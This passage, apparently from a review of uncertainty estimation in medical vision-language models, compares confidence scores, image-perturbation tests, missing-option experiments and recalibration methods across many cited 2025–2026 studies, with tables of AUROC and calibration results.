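Across 16 combinations of model and question set, CEBaG had an average AUROC of 0.679, compared with 0.596 for VASE and 0.574 for semantic entropy. The image term added little, since the standard deviation σ alone reached 0.670. The image term alone reached 0.590.

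CEBaG's largest gains over VASE were on PathVQA, where the labels are doubtful. All three research teams labelled answers with GREEN, a model that compares a radiology text with a reference. Liao and colleagues told their reviewers that they could not use PathVQA because GREEN was trained on radiology and does not generalize to other fields. Without PathVQA, CEBaG's lead over VASE falls from about 0.08 to 0.06.

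| Method | Inputs compared | Model runs per question | Test data | AUROC | Semantic entropy in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | Real image with none, black, noisy and blurred | 5 short runs | 7 models, 3 datasets, yes/no questions | 0.736 on average | 0.555 |
| VASE | Mild changes with added noise | 20 sampled answers | 2 models, 2 datasets, open-ended questions | 0.667–0.878 | 0.636–0.865 |
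| VIHD | Full image with most-attended parts masked | 20 sampled answers | 2 models, 3 datasets, all questions | 0.716–0.789 | 0.474–0.540 |
| CEBaG | Real image with none | 1 answer and 2 scoring runs | 4 models, 3 datasets | 0.679 on average | 0.574 |

The methods cannot be ranked by their AUROCs, because the models, questions and labels differ. As published, all four need access to the model's probabilities or internal states. Only CAS needs labelled answers to compute its score, but a hospital would need them to set a threshold for any of the methods.

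### Answers that depend on the image and are wrong

A model can use the image and still misinterpret it. *PROVE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brain MRI with a lesion in the patient's left hemisphere. By convention, radiologists view such images as if facing the patient, so the left hemisphere appears on the right side of the image. Three of the four models tested answered "right". Their answer could well change if the image were blank, and a test of dependence would then count that change in their favor. Asking again would not help either, because the models would apply the same wrong convention.

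An answer can also depend on the image without depending on the disease. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They took 219 images with an outlined lesion, including colonoscopy frames, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans, and used software to replace the lesion with plausible tissue. In a control version, the software filled a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact.

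Their measure, the evidence sensitivity gap, counts how often a model denies the finding, by answering "absent" or declining to decide:

$$\text{Gap}=P(\text{denied}\mid\text{lesion erased})-P(\text{denied}\mid\text{control edit})$$

A perfect reader would have a gap of 1, while a model that always gives the same answer or reacts only to signs of editing would have a gap of zero. The nine models had gaps of 0.269 to 0.470. They were right on 82.9% to 88.8% of the images with a lesion, but still reported the lesion on 41.1% to 61.6% of the images from which it had been erased.

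The researchers also replaced 183 of the images with plain grey ones. None of the models reported a finding on any of them, and all asked for a better image. This test alone would have suggested that every answer depended on the visual evidence, but many answers did not depend on the lesion. The surrounding tissue or an instrument in the frame may have been enough to produce a "yes".

A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, each reading images from their own field, still saw the finding in 16 of 36 images from which it had been erased. In the 20 they judged free of it, the models reported it 43.3% of the time (95% interval, 31.7% to 56.1%). Some questions asked about any abnormality, so a different abnormality in the image could justify a "yes". But when the question named the finding, the models still reported it in 37.7% to 53.5% of the erased images.

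Gurram and colleagues then trained a small model on these edited images. After training, it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. On unedited pairs of colonoscopy frames from the same patient, one with a polyp and one without, its gap was only 0.243, the same as before training. A model can therefore get much better at a test with altered images without getting better at using ordinary ones.

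### Right answers that do not need the image

A test of whether an answer depends on the image would flag some right answers, because some questions can be answered from the text. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), researchers chose 60 Italian medical exam questions that they judged to require the image, and replaced each image with a blank placeholder. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9%, but that of the other three models fell by only 2.4% to 8.5%, according to *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. Each question included a description of the patient, and a doctor might also guess the diagnosis from that.

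*Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) used the same 60 questions to test whether a model gives up an answer more easily when the answer doesn't depend on the image. One leading model had answered 38 of them correctly every time, both with and without the image. When the researchers asked whether it was sure, it changed 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one. When they claimed that three specialists disagreed, it changed 94.4% and 98.1%. Challenging an answer therefore did not reveal whether it came from the image. The model identified the image as blank on 35 questions but still answered 29 of them.

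Benchmarks may contain patterns that don't occur in hospitals. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that a text-only model with three billion parameters, trained on questions and answers without their images, beat radiologists and all the leading models it tested on a chest X-ray benchmark. When researchers calculate AUROC, they count an answer that follows such a pattern as correct, so a confidence measure that gives the answer a low score gets a worse AUROC. That low score would be appropriate in a clinic where the pattern doesn't hold.

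For yes/no questions, the test's result can also depend on which answer the model gave. In the chest X-ray study, three models that do use the image were also given random noise or a photograph of a cat, and whenever they answered, they said "no". Every correct "yes" therefore seemed to depend on the X-ray and every correct "no" seemed not to, even though the model may have read the X-ray to reach a correct "no". A confidence score based on this test would favor "yes" answers, much as stated confidence did on brain MRI.

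Covering only the relevant part of the X-ray avoids some of these problems. When the researchers blacked out the region a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, the same three models changed 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers. When they covered a region of the same size in a comparable position, the models changed 9.6% to 15.3%. The answers that changed had lower confidence initially. For Qwen3-VL-32B, average confidence was 82.3% for correct answers that changed and 93.5% for those that did not. A confidence threshold would therefore tend to select answers that do not depend on the marked region.

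An answer that stays the same when the marked region is covered may still have a sound basis. Two radiologists took a similar test on 100 X-rays with a finding, and covering the marked region changed 38.4% of one's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. Both could often still recognise the disease from the rest of the image.

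## Harder image types and questions with no correct option

Most of the tests so far pool many kinds of questions, and every question has a correct answer that the model could give. In a hospital, however, the model will read some types of image badly, and a doctor may ask whether an X-ray shows pneumonia or an effusion when it shows neither. Fazla and colleagues tested whether confidence scores give any warning in these situations.

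### Eight scores on the same questions

The test set has 1,680 multiple-choice questions from GMAI-MMBench, 210 for each of eight image types: CT, MRI, X-ray, endoscopy, histopathology (tissue samples), other microscopy, fundus photography (the back of the eye) and dermoscopy (magnified skin). Each question has two to five options. All 12 models had low accuracy, from 33.9% for Molmo-7B to 47.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. GPT-4.1-Mini, the only proprietary model, scored 43.0%.

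Three of the eight scores use token probabilities: the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen option's token, and the mean and maximum NLL of the whole answer. Two measure agreement among sampled answers, and two measure the spread of their embeddings. The last, PRO, combines approaches by taking the entropy of the sampled answers' probabilities. The table gives AUROC followed by expected calibration error (ECE) for one score of each main type. The agreement score is the majority share, and the embedding score is the radial dispersion score (RDS).

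| Model | Option token | Agreement | Embedding spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.578 / 0.559 | 0.508 / 0.594 | 0.516 / 0.521 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.491 / 0.333 | 0.549 / 0.451 | 0.549 / 0.150 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.720 / 0.205 | 0.657 / 0.281 | 0.612 / 0.231 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 0.642 / 0.398 | 0.571 / 0.426 | 0.568 / 0.397 |

The option-token score had the highest AUROC, or one statistically indistinguishable from the highest, on all 12 models except Molmo-7B. But it was badly calibrated on several models. MedGemma-4B was right 37.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.559, which suggests that its average confidence was about 93%.

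No score was the best calibrated in every case. PRO did well on the Qwen models and RDS on the Molmo models, and the researchers suggest these two for displaying confidence to clinicians. But PRO's ECE was 0.197 on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so a displayed percentage would be off by about 20 points on average, which makes the advice hard to follow for that model. These errors also depend on how the researchers converted each score to a 0-to-1 scale. They set the top of the scale near the highest uncertainty each model reached on 1,000 other questions.

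The sampling settings may explain part of the gap between the option token and agreement. The researchers used a temperature of 0.6, which makes probable tokens more probable, and nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 90%. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.80 and option B 0.20. The temperature changes these to 0.91 and 0.09, and nucleus sampling then removes B. All ten samples are A, as they would be if A had started at 0.99. Only reordering the options could then reveal the model's doubt through agreement, whereas the token probability shows it directly.

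In *Mind the Gap*, two of the same researchers, Testoni and Calixto (2026), compared uncertainty scores on a text-only benchmark of 1,810 clinical questions and found that semantic entropy did best. The two results are compatible, although they seem to conflict, because the token scores in *Mind the Gap* covered the whole written answer, including its wording, and the researchers didn't test the chosen option's token by itself.

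### Why the scores fail on some image types

Fazla and colleagues broke down the results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model they tested, by image type. Its accuracy was 69.3% on MRI, where the uncertainty scores also ranked answers best and were best calibrated. CT and X-ray came next, followed by dermoscopy, then fundus photography and microscopy. On endoscopy and histopathology, accuracy was 34.2% and 32.3%, no score had an AUROC above about 0.60, and ECE was about 0.40. For any single score, performance differed more between MRI and histopathology than it did between the best and worst scores overall.

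Some of this drop in AUROC is unavoidable. Suppose every question has four options, and a model either knows the answer or guesses. Suppose also that a perfect uncertainty score gives one value to everything the model knows and a higher value to every guess. For 100 questions of each kind:

| | Easier image type | Harder image type |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 59 | 11 |
| Right guesses | 10 | 22 |
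| Wrong guesses | 31 | 67 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 33% |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.67 |

The score detects every guess in both columns, but its AUROC is much lower on the harder images because two-thirds of the right answers there are lucky guesses, which no score can separate from unlucky ones. An AUROC near 0.60 on histopathology is therefore weaker evidence against a confidence score than it seems.

The calibration error is harder to excuse, because a good score would give each guess a confidence of about 25%, which would keep ECE near zero however little the model knew. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an accuracy of about a third and an ECE of about 0.40 on the two hardest image types, so its average confidence on them was probably over 70%.

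Other models mostly followed the same pattern. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC across the eight image types was at least 0.5 in 74 of the 96 combinations of model and score, but only 0.055 for MedGemma-4B with semantic entropy and −0.495 for Molmo-7B with the option token. In both cases the score did little better than chance overall, so its AUROC could vary little between image types. Accuracy was less closely linked to calibration, and with PRO on Qwen2-VL-7B, calibration was worse on the image types the model answered more accurately.

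Each of these correlations is based on eight points. The 96 combinations are also far from independent, because all eight scores for a model use the same accuracies.

Different image types come with different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that the images themselves are the cause. Among responses that named no option, the researchers found that most of the genuine refusals were in counting, severity grading and histopathology. For example, several models responded with requests for more context when told to count lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. Testoni and Calixto found that the reliability of uncertainty scores also varied by medical specialty and question type when no images were involved.

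A hospital would therefore need to test a confidence score separately on each image type and task it plans to use the score for. That takes many labelled cases. Even with 210 questions, at an accuracy of one-third, an AUROC of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.08.

### Removing the correct option

Benchmark questions normally list the right answer. To test what happens when they don't, Fazla and colleagues made two altered versions of each question. For example, a photograph might show mild diabetic damage to the retina, with the options no damage, mild, advanced and very severe. One version adds a fifth option, "None of the options is correct", which is wrong because "mild" is still listed. The other replaces "mild" with the new option, which is then the right answer.

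Adding a "none" option lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but replacing the correct option with it lowered accuracy by 12.3 to 32.7 points. Ten of the 12 models then scored below 18%. No question has more than five options, so random guessing would score at least 20%. These models therefore chose "none" less often than random guessing would.

Uncertainty should have risen as accuracy fell. The table shows how much average uncertainty (on a scale of 0 to 100) changed when the correct option was replaced.

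| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in option-token uncertainty | Change in disagreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 6.4% | +2.1 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% | 9.5% | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 1.6% | −28.3 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 31.4% | +2.4 | +11.3 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 30.7% | +0.6 | +0.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B was a partial exception because disagreement among its samples rose almost as much as its accuracy fell. The ECE of its agreement score therefore worsened by only 2.5 points, compared with 12.1 points for its option-token score. MedGemma-4B's option-token ECE worsened by 27.2 points.

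Disagreement among GPT-4.1-Mini's sampled answers would have misled a hospital that used it as a warning. It rose by 22.1 points when the researchers added the "none" option and left the correct answer in place, but by only 0.4 when they removed the correct answer. The larger rise probably occurred because the extra option gave the samples one more answer to choose from.

The option token also became worse at ranking answers. Its AUROC fell for every model and ended below 0.5 for eight of the 12. These models were usually more confident when they chose a wrong option from the list than when they correctly chose "none", so a confidence threshold would accept the wrong answers first.

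This test is artificial because real clinical questions rarely come with a list of options. The researchers also did not check that a clinician could answer every original question. They found some with options that did not match the question or the image, so "none" might have been a fair answer to those from the start.

Models differ in whether they choose "none of the options" when the image is useless or missing. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced mammograms with blank images, unrelated photographs or no image, and asked for the BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. InternVL and Qwen chose "none of the options" 75% to 100% of the time. Lingshu chose it only for unrelated photographs, and MedGemma never chose it.

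The models' confidence in these choices was inconsistent. Qwen's confidence was close to 100 whenever it chose "none", while InternVL's was about 0 when there was no image, even though both had answered appropriately. A hospital that used one confidence threshold for every response would accept Qwen's answers and reject InternVL's, so it should handle "none" separately from diagnoses.

### Predicting which right answers will change

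Uncertainty barely changed when the correct option was missing, but its level on the original question helped predict which answers would become wrong. Fazla and colleagues tested this on the questions that a model had first answered correctly. In this test, an AUROC of 0.5 means that uncertainty was no higher for the answers that became wrong than for those that stayed right.

| Original option-token uncertainty | AUROC, "none" added | AUROC, correct option replaced |
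|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.798 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 0.773 | 0.626 |
| Range over all 12 models | 0.672–0.872 | 0.576–0.770 |

When "none" replaced the correct option, an answer counted as staying right if the model switched to "none". Predicting which answers would become wrong was harder in this case, and 12 of the 96 combinations of model and score did barely better than chance at best. With the maximum NLL on MedGemma-27B, the AUROC was 0.349, so the answers that became wrong had tended to receive more confident scores before the replacement.

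Wrong answers with above-average uncertainty were also more likely to become right when the researchers changed the options. The uncertainty score therefore seems to measure how easily an answer changes, which is useful to know but differs from the chance that the answer is correct.

A hospital could not apply this result directly, because it doesn't know which answers are right. The result does give a further reason to review low-confidence answers, since even the right ones may depend on how the question lists its options. It gives little reassurance about answers with higher confidence. About 60% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's right answers became wrong when the correct option was removed, and an AUROC of 0.648 is too low to identify a group of answers that would reliably stay right.

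### Scans without the tumour

Sometimes the options include the correct answer, but the image lacks the evidence needed to choose between them, as may happen when someone uploads only part of a scan. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested this with brain MRI from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere. Laboratory analysis of the tissue had confirmed each diagnosis.

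The researchers gave each model a series of slices, typically about 20, and asked it to answer "glioblastoma", "metastasis" or "unsure", choosing "unsure" if the evidence was insufficient. They then removed every slice on which two neuroradiologists had outlined tumour or the swelling around it, and asked again. They did this for contrast-enhanced scans, made after an injection that highlights the tumour, and for T2 scans, which highlight water and therefore swelling.

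| Model | Scan | Accuracy, all slices | "Unsure", all slices | "Unsure", tumour slices removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Contrast | 80.0% | 0% | 41.1% |
| | T2 | 63.3% | 10.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Contrast | 72.2% | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| | T2 | 52.2% | 8.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Contrast | 60.0% | 3.3% | 68.9% |
| | T2 | 45.6% | 28.9% | 98.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | Contrast | 63.6% | 2.3% | 23.9% |
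| | T2 | 47.8% | 34.4% | 72.2% |

All four models abstained much more often when the tumour slices were removed, a better result than in the missing-option test, where removing the correct option had almost no effect. But without those slices, MedGemma-27B still gave a diagnosis for 76.1% of the contrast scans, and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most accurate model on complete scans, did so for 58.9%. Every model also abstained less on contrast scans, which it read more accurately.

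The remaining slices might have contained enough indirect evidence for a diagnosis. To check, a neuroradiologist who didn't know the diagnoses read 30 of the shortened series, and judged the evidence insufficient and answered "unsure" for all of them. The study recorded only the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether a confidence score would have flagged the diagnoses the models should have withheld.

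Stronger instructions helped somewhat. When the researchers explicitly told GPT-5.4 to select "unsure" if the evidence did not allow a definite diagnosis, its abstention rate on the shortened series rose from 73.3% to 80.0% for contrast scans and from 90.0% to 97.8% for T2. The model still gave a diagnosis for one in five of the shortened contrast series. Its abstention rate on complete scans hardly changed, so the instruction did not make it more cautious across the board.

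However, abstention was a poor guide to instability. Khoramfar and colleagues also reordered the slices, reworded the prompt and swapped the order of the two diagnoses in it. The swap alone changed MedGemma-27B's answer for 59.1% of contrast scans and 67.8% of T2 scans. GPT-5.4 was steadier, at 5.6% and 11.1%, but when any of these changes altered its answer, the new answer was never "unsure".

### Covered skin lesions

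The prompt made a much bigger difference in a test on skin photographs. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered the main lesion in 200 images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model abstained on only 12% of them. On the rest, it tended to diagnose basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and in one example it described features of a lesion that was not visible.

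The researchers then had the model describe the lesion's location, type, shape, colour and texture before choosing a diagnosis. With this prompt, it abstained on 72% of the covered images. The published prompts list only diagnoses, without an option such as "unsure", so the model had to give an answer that wasn't on the list to abstain.

Accuracy on ordinary images went up, which would not happen if the prompt simply made the model refuse everything. On Fitzpatrick17k, one of the skin collections, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 24.8%. The share of the model's attention that went to the image also rose, from 2.85% to 3.98%, a relative increase of 40%. This is consistent with the model using the image more, although attention alone can't establish that the diagnosis depended on it.

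A covered lesion is also easier to notice than a missing one. When Gurram and colleagues replaced lesions with plausible tissue, commercial models often still reported the lesions. The 72% figure applies to one small model and one kind of alteration, so a hospital shouldn't assume the same prompt would work as well on an incomplete scan.

### How much applies to the strongest models

All 12 models in the eight-score benchmark got most of its questions wrong, but commercial models have improved quickly since those 12 were released. CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India runs a test of difficult cases called Radiology's Last Exam. In September 2025, every major model the lab tested scored lower than radiology trainees. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that the next Gemini model scored higher than the trainees on the same 50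 cases.

The second version of the exam also tests confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models took it, and for each of the 200 cases they either gave an answer with a confidence rating from 0 to 4 or answered "I don't know". A right answer gains more points when confidence is higher, a wrong one loses as many points as a right one would have gained at the same confidence, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

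This score mixes accuracy with the quality of the confidence ratings. A model that answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 69% of them right would also score about 760, although its ratings would not help identify the wrong answers. The breakdown of responses is more informative than the score. Several leading commercial models made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Open-weight and medical models did worse. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

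Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at passing doubtful cases to a radiologist. A hospital that chose a model by accuracy alone would not have picked the one that was best at referring these cases.

The problem is clearer in less expensive commercial models, whose stated confidence hardly varied on skin photographs taken by patients. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-4o-mini to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Across 318 cases, their average confidence in their leading diagnosis was 4.1 to 4.2, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5.

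These ratings barely correlated with three dermatologists' confidence in the same cases (0.05 to 0.18). A case that is hard for doctors could be easy for a model, so this alone doesn't prove the ratings were wrong. But when the models gave the top rating of 5, Gemini's diagnosis agreed with the dermatologists' only 67% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's only 47%.

Newer models still differ widely in how safely they handle doubtful cases. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a benchmark of diagnostic safety, gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 73.5 and GPT-6 Astra 68.8 on 900 cases. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored −116.6, which is worse than sending every patient to a clinician. AI models, including some on the leaderboard, wrote the reference answers, and the test measures decisions about patients rather than confidence in answers about images. The evidence is indirect, but it is a good reason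 not to judge leading models by how small ones behave.

The exact AUROCs from the open-weight models are therefore unlikely to carry over. More accurate models make fewer lucky guesses, which should make it easier to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The missing-option result may also have changed a lot, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-4.1-Mini already recognised a missing answer far more often than the other ten models.

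Confident errors are more likely to persist, since commercial models make them on both radiology cases and skin photographs. Gemma-4-12B's confident errors on brain MRI showed that greater accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce them, though Sabbaghziarani and colleagues caution that this model is only one example and processes images differently from the others.

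## Recalibrating scores and training models to report confidence

Even the more accurate models make confident errors, so a hospital may want to correct their scores. It can use post-hoc recalibration, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its scores using answers that someone has marked right or wrong. It can also change the prompts or the training so that the model itself gives better scores.

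### Overconfidence in eight models

To measure how much correction is needed, Byun and colleagues tested eight open-weight models from three families on 2,012 English questions (670 yes/no and 1,342 open-ended) from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019. They used two confidence scores, the agreement among 20 sampled answers and the model's stated confidence. The table gives the results for agreement.

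| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 22.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 19.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 21.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 20.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 27.9 |

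Every model was overconfident, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was always larger on open-ended questions than on yes/no questions. For InternVL3-38B, it was 29.4 points on open-ended questions and 6.7 on yes/no questions.

Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. Byun and colleagues compared each model with the next larger one in its family, on yes/no questions, open-ended questions and both together. The larger model was better calibrated in eight of the 15 comparisons and worse in seven.

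Changing the prompt improved calibration for some models and worsened it for others. On open-ended questions, asking for three guesses with probabilities lowered the average adaptive calibration error (ACE) of stated confidence from 0.418 to 0.358 across the three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Most of the drop came from InternVL3-8B, whose error fell from 0.352 to 0.149, while Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 0.363 to 0.420.

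Asking for step-by-step reasoning before each sampled answer lowered the error of all three Qwen models on open-ended questions, in the best case from 0.349 to 0.215. It raised the error of both LLaVA-NeXT models and took about 20 times as many tokens. A hospital could therefore find a prompt that helps its own model, but the same prompt may not work on another.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

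Recalibration uses labelled answers to learn what each score has meant in practice. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two numbers, *a* and *b*, to convert a confidence *c* into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+b)}}$$

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Histogram binning groups scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy of the labelled answers in its bin.

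Suppose a hospital labels 100 answers, and the model has stated a confidence of 80%, 90% or 100% for each. Its average confidence is 92%, but only 52 answers are right. The best-fitting Platt curve has *a* = 4.05 and *b* = −3.65. With one bin for each stated value, the three methods give:

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
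| 80% | 6 of 20 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 24 of 40 | 50% | 57.5% | 60% |
| 100% | 22 of 40 | 60% | 57.5% | 55% |

Answers given with 100% confidence were correct slightly less often than those given with 90%. Platt scaling still scores the 100% group higher, isotonic regression gives both groups the same score, and histogram binning scores the 90% group higher. Histogram binning matches the accuracy of these 100 answers exactly, but with 40 answers in a group the margin of error is about 15 points, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

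Platt scaling cannot improve the ranking of answers by confidence. It applies a strictly increasing function to the scores, which preserves their order and any ties. AUROC depends only on how each correct answer's score compares with each incorrect answer's, so it stays the same.

Byun and colleagues fitted and tested the corrections on different parts of the pooled questions, rotating through five parts. The results for stated confidence, averaged over the same three mid-sized models, were:

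| Questions | Measure | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | ECE | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Open-ended | ACE | 0.418 | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| Yes/no | ECE | 0.243 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Yes/no | ACE | 0.243 | 0.109 | 0.100 |

On open-ended questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 90%, far more than with any change of prompt. The ACE figures look less impressive, but chance may explain much of the remaining error. With ten bins, each test part would have about 27 open-ended questions per bin, so even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ACE of about 0.08. The corresponding figure for yes/no questions would be about 0.10.

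A score with a low calibration error may still be poor at separating wrong answers from right ones. After Platt scaling, InternVL3-8B's stated confidence on yes/no questions still had an AUROC of 0.522, where 0.5 is chance, so the corrected percentages would hardly help a radiologist choose which answers to check.

A single curve can also hide differences between kinds of question. In *Scene graph-guided uncertainty decomposition improves confidence calibration in surgical visual question answering*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that is well calibrated when asked whether an instrument is present but overconfident when asked whether it is blocking the view of a duct. One curve for both would make confidence too low for the first kind of answer and too high for the second. Byun and colleagues avoided part of this problem by fitting yes/no and open-ended questions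 separately.

### Adding a second signal

To change the ranking, a correction needs information that the original score lacks. Byun and colleagues' hallucination-aware calibration adds a second signal, *h*, to the Platt formula:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+bh+d)}}$$

For *h*, the study used VASE, which measures how much sampled answers vary and gives extra weight to the effect of altering the image. A higher VASE score means more uncertainty, so *b* was not positive in any of the 160 fits.

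Suppose *a* = 4, *b* = −1 and *d* = −3. An answer with a confidence of 0.95 and a VASE score of 1.2 gets a probability of 40%. A second answer, with a confidence of 0.85 and a VASE score of 0.2, gets 55%, so it now ranks above the first.

The method raised AUROC by a reported average of 5.3 points. The gain was 7.3 points on open-ended questions and 10.1 for stated confidence on those questions. Averaging the published results for the eight models gives:

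| Questions | Original score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Agreement | 0.702 | 0.745 |
| Open-ended | Stated confidence | 0.629 | 0.730 |
| Yes/no | Agreement | 0.612 | 0.645 |
| Yes/no | Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.609 |

Part of the large gain for stated confidence comes from sampling, because stated confidence takes one answer and VASE takes 20. A hospital that can generate 20 answers could already get 0.702 from plain agreement, so the second signal would add only about three or four points.

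On yes/no questions, the gain came mainly from the Qwen models. AUROC for agreement rose from 0.551 to 0.639 for Qwen3-VL-8B but barely changed for LLaVA-NeXT-7B (0.598 to 0.597). VASE correlated much more weakly with correctness on these questions (−0.16 to −0.20) than on open-ended ones (−0.46 to −0.48).

Replacing VASE with the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" raised AUROC by a further 0.150 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.063 for InternVL3-8B. This difference is essentially the ordinary option probability, which requires no sampling.

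Even on open-ended questions, some gains over a simple uncertainty score were tiny. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the combined score reached 0.725, compared with 0.723 for semantic entropy alone. Stable wrongness also remains a problem because VASE does not detect it.

### Questioning the model further

Some researchers have tried to get better confidence through more elaborate questioning. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, a study first presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2025, modelled their method on a police interrogation:

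1. The prompt warns the model that it will be punished for confident wrong answers, and asks for an answer and a confidence.
2. A second prompt challenges the answer, asks for an explanation, or does both.
3. A separate language model, Llama 3 8B, reads the question, the answer, the confidence and the reply, and gives a new confidence.

The evaluation covered four models with up to seven billion parameters, using 1,179 closed-ended questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and an earlier competition dataset. Every model had a lower average ECE than when it was simply asked for its confidence. LLaVA-Med had the largest drop, from 44.3% to 26.2%, and MedVLM-R1 had the lowest final value, 14.5%.

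Confidence scores still ranked answers poorly after questioning, with an average AUROC of 55% to 59%. For MedVLM-R1, the three-guess prompt did slightly better than questioning. The "expert" model receives no image, so it can judge whether an explanation is convincing but can't check it against the scan.

Du and colleagues do not report whether the challenges changed accuracy. Their main results use the punishment warning with the challenge, one of six combinations they compared on the same three test sets, so this choice may make the method look slightly better than it is. They did not test it on any other dataset or compare it with Platt scaling, the natural alternative. On Byun and colleagues' yes/no questions, Platt scaling cut the ACE of a similar LLaVA-NeXT model from 0.371 to 0.123 without a second conversation.

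### Training the stated number

*Just how sure are you?* (June 2026) describes how to train a model to state its confidence more accurately. The researchers made four versions of each multiple-choice question by pairing either the real image or a black one with either the original options or a shuffled set with new wrong answers. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its confidence.

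The training minimises a sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{Brier}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{anchor}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{align}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}$$

The Brier term penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the target. The anchor term pulls confidence towards 0.5, to stop it collapsing to very high or very low values. The KL term keeps the model's answers close to those of the untrained model.

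The alignment term compares two versions of a question. If *ĉ* is the stated confidence and *â* is the share of right answers, then for versions *j* and *k*:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\bigl[(\hat c_j-\hat c_k)-(\hat a_j-\hat a_k)\bigr]^2$$

Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time with the real image and 30% of the time with a black one, but reports 90% and 80% confidence. Accuracy falls by 0.5 and confidence by 0.1, so the penalty is (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16. The model can reduce the penalty by reporting lower confidence when the image is black.

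The researchers trained MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA. They tested both models on other questions from that set and on two benchmarks not used in training, PMC-VQA and the much harder MedXpertQA. The table shows MedGemma's results before and after training. The last column is the ECE the trained model would have had with a stated confidence of 50% for every answer.

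| Test set | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE at a constant 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% → 80.5% | 0.628 → 0.926 | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.305 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% → 46.3% | 0.533 → 0.640 | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.037 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% → 23.4% | 0.486 → 0.514 | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.266 |

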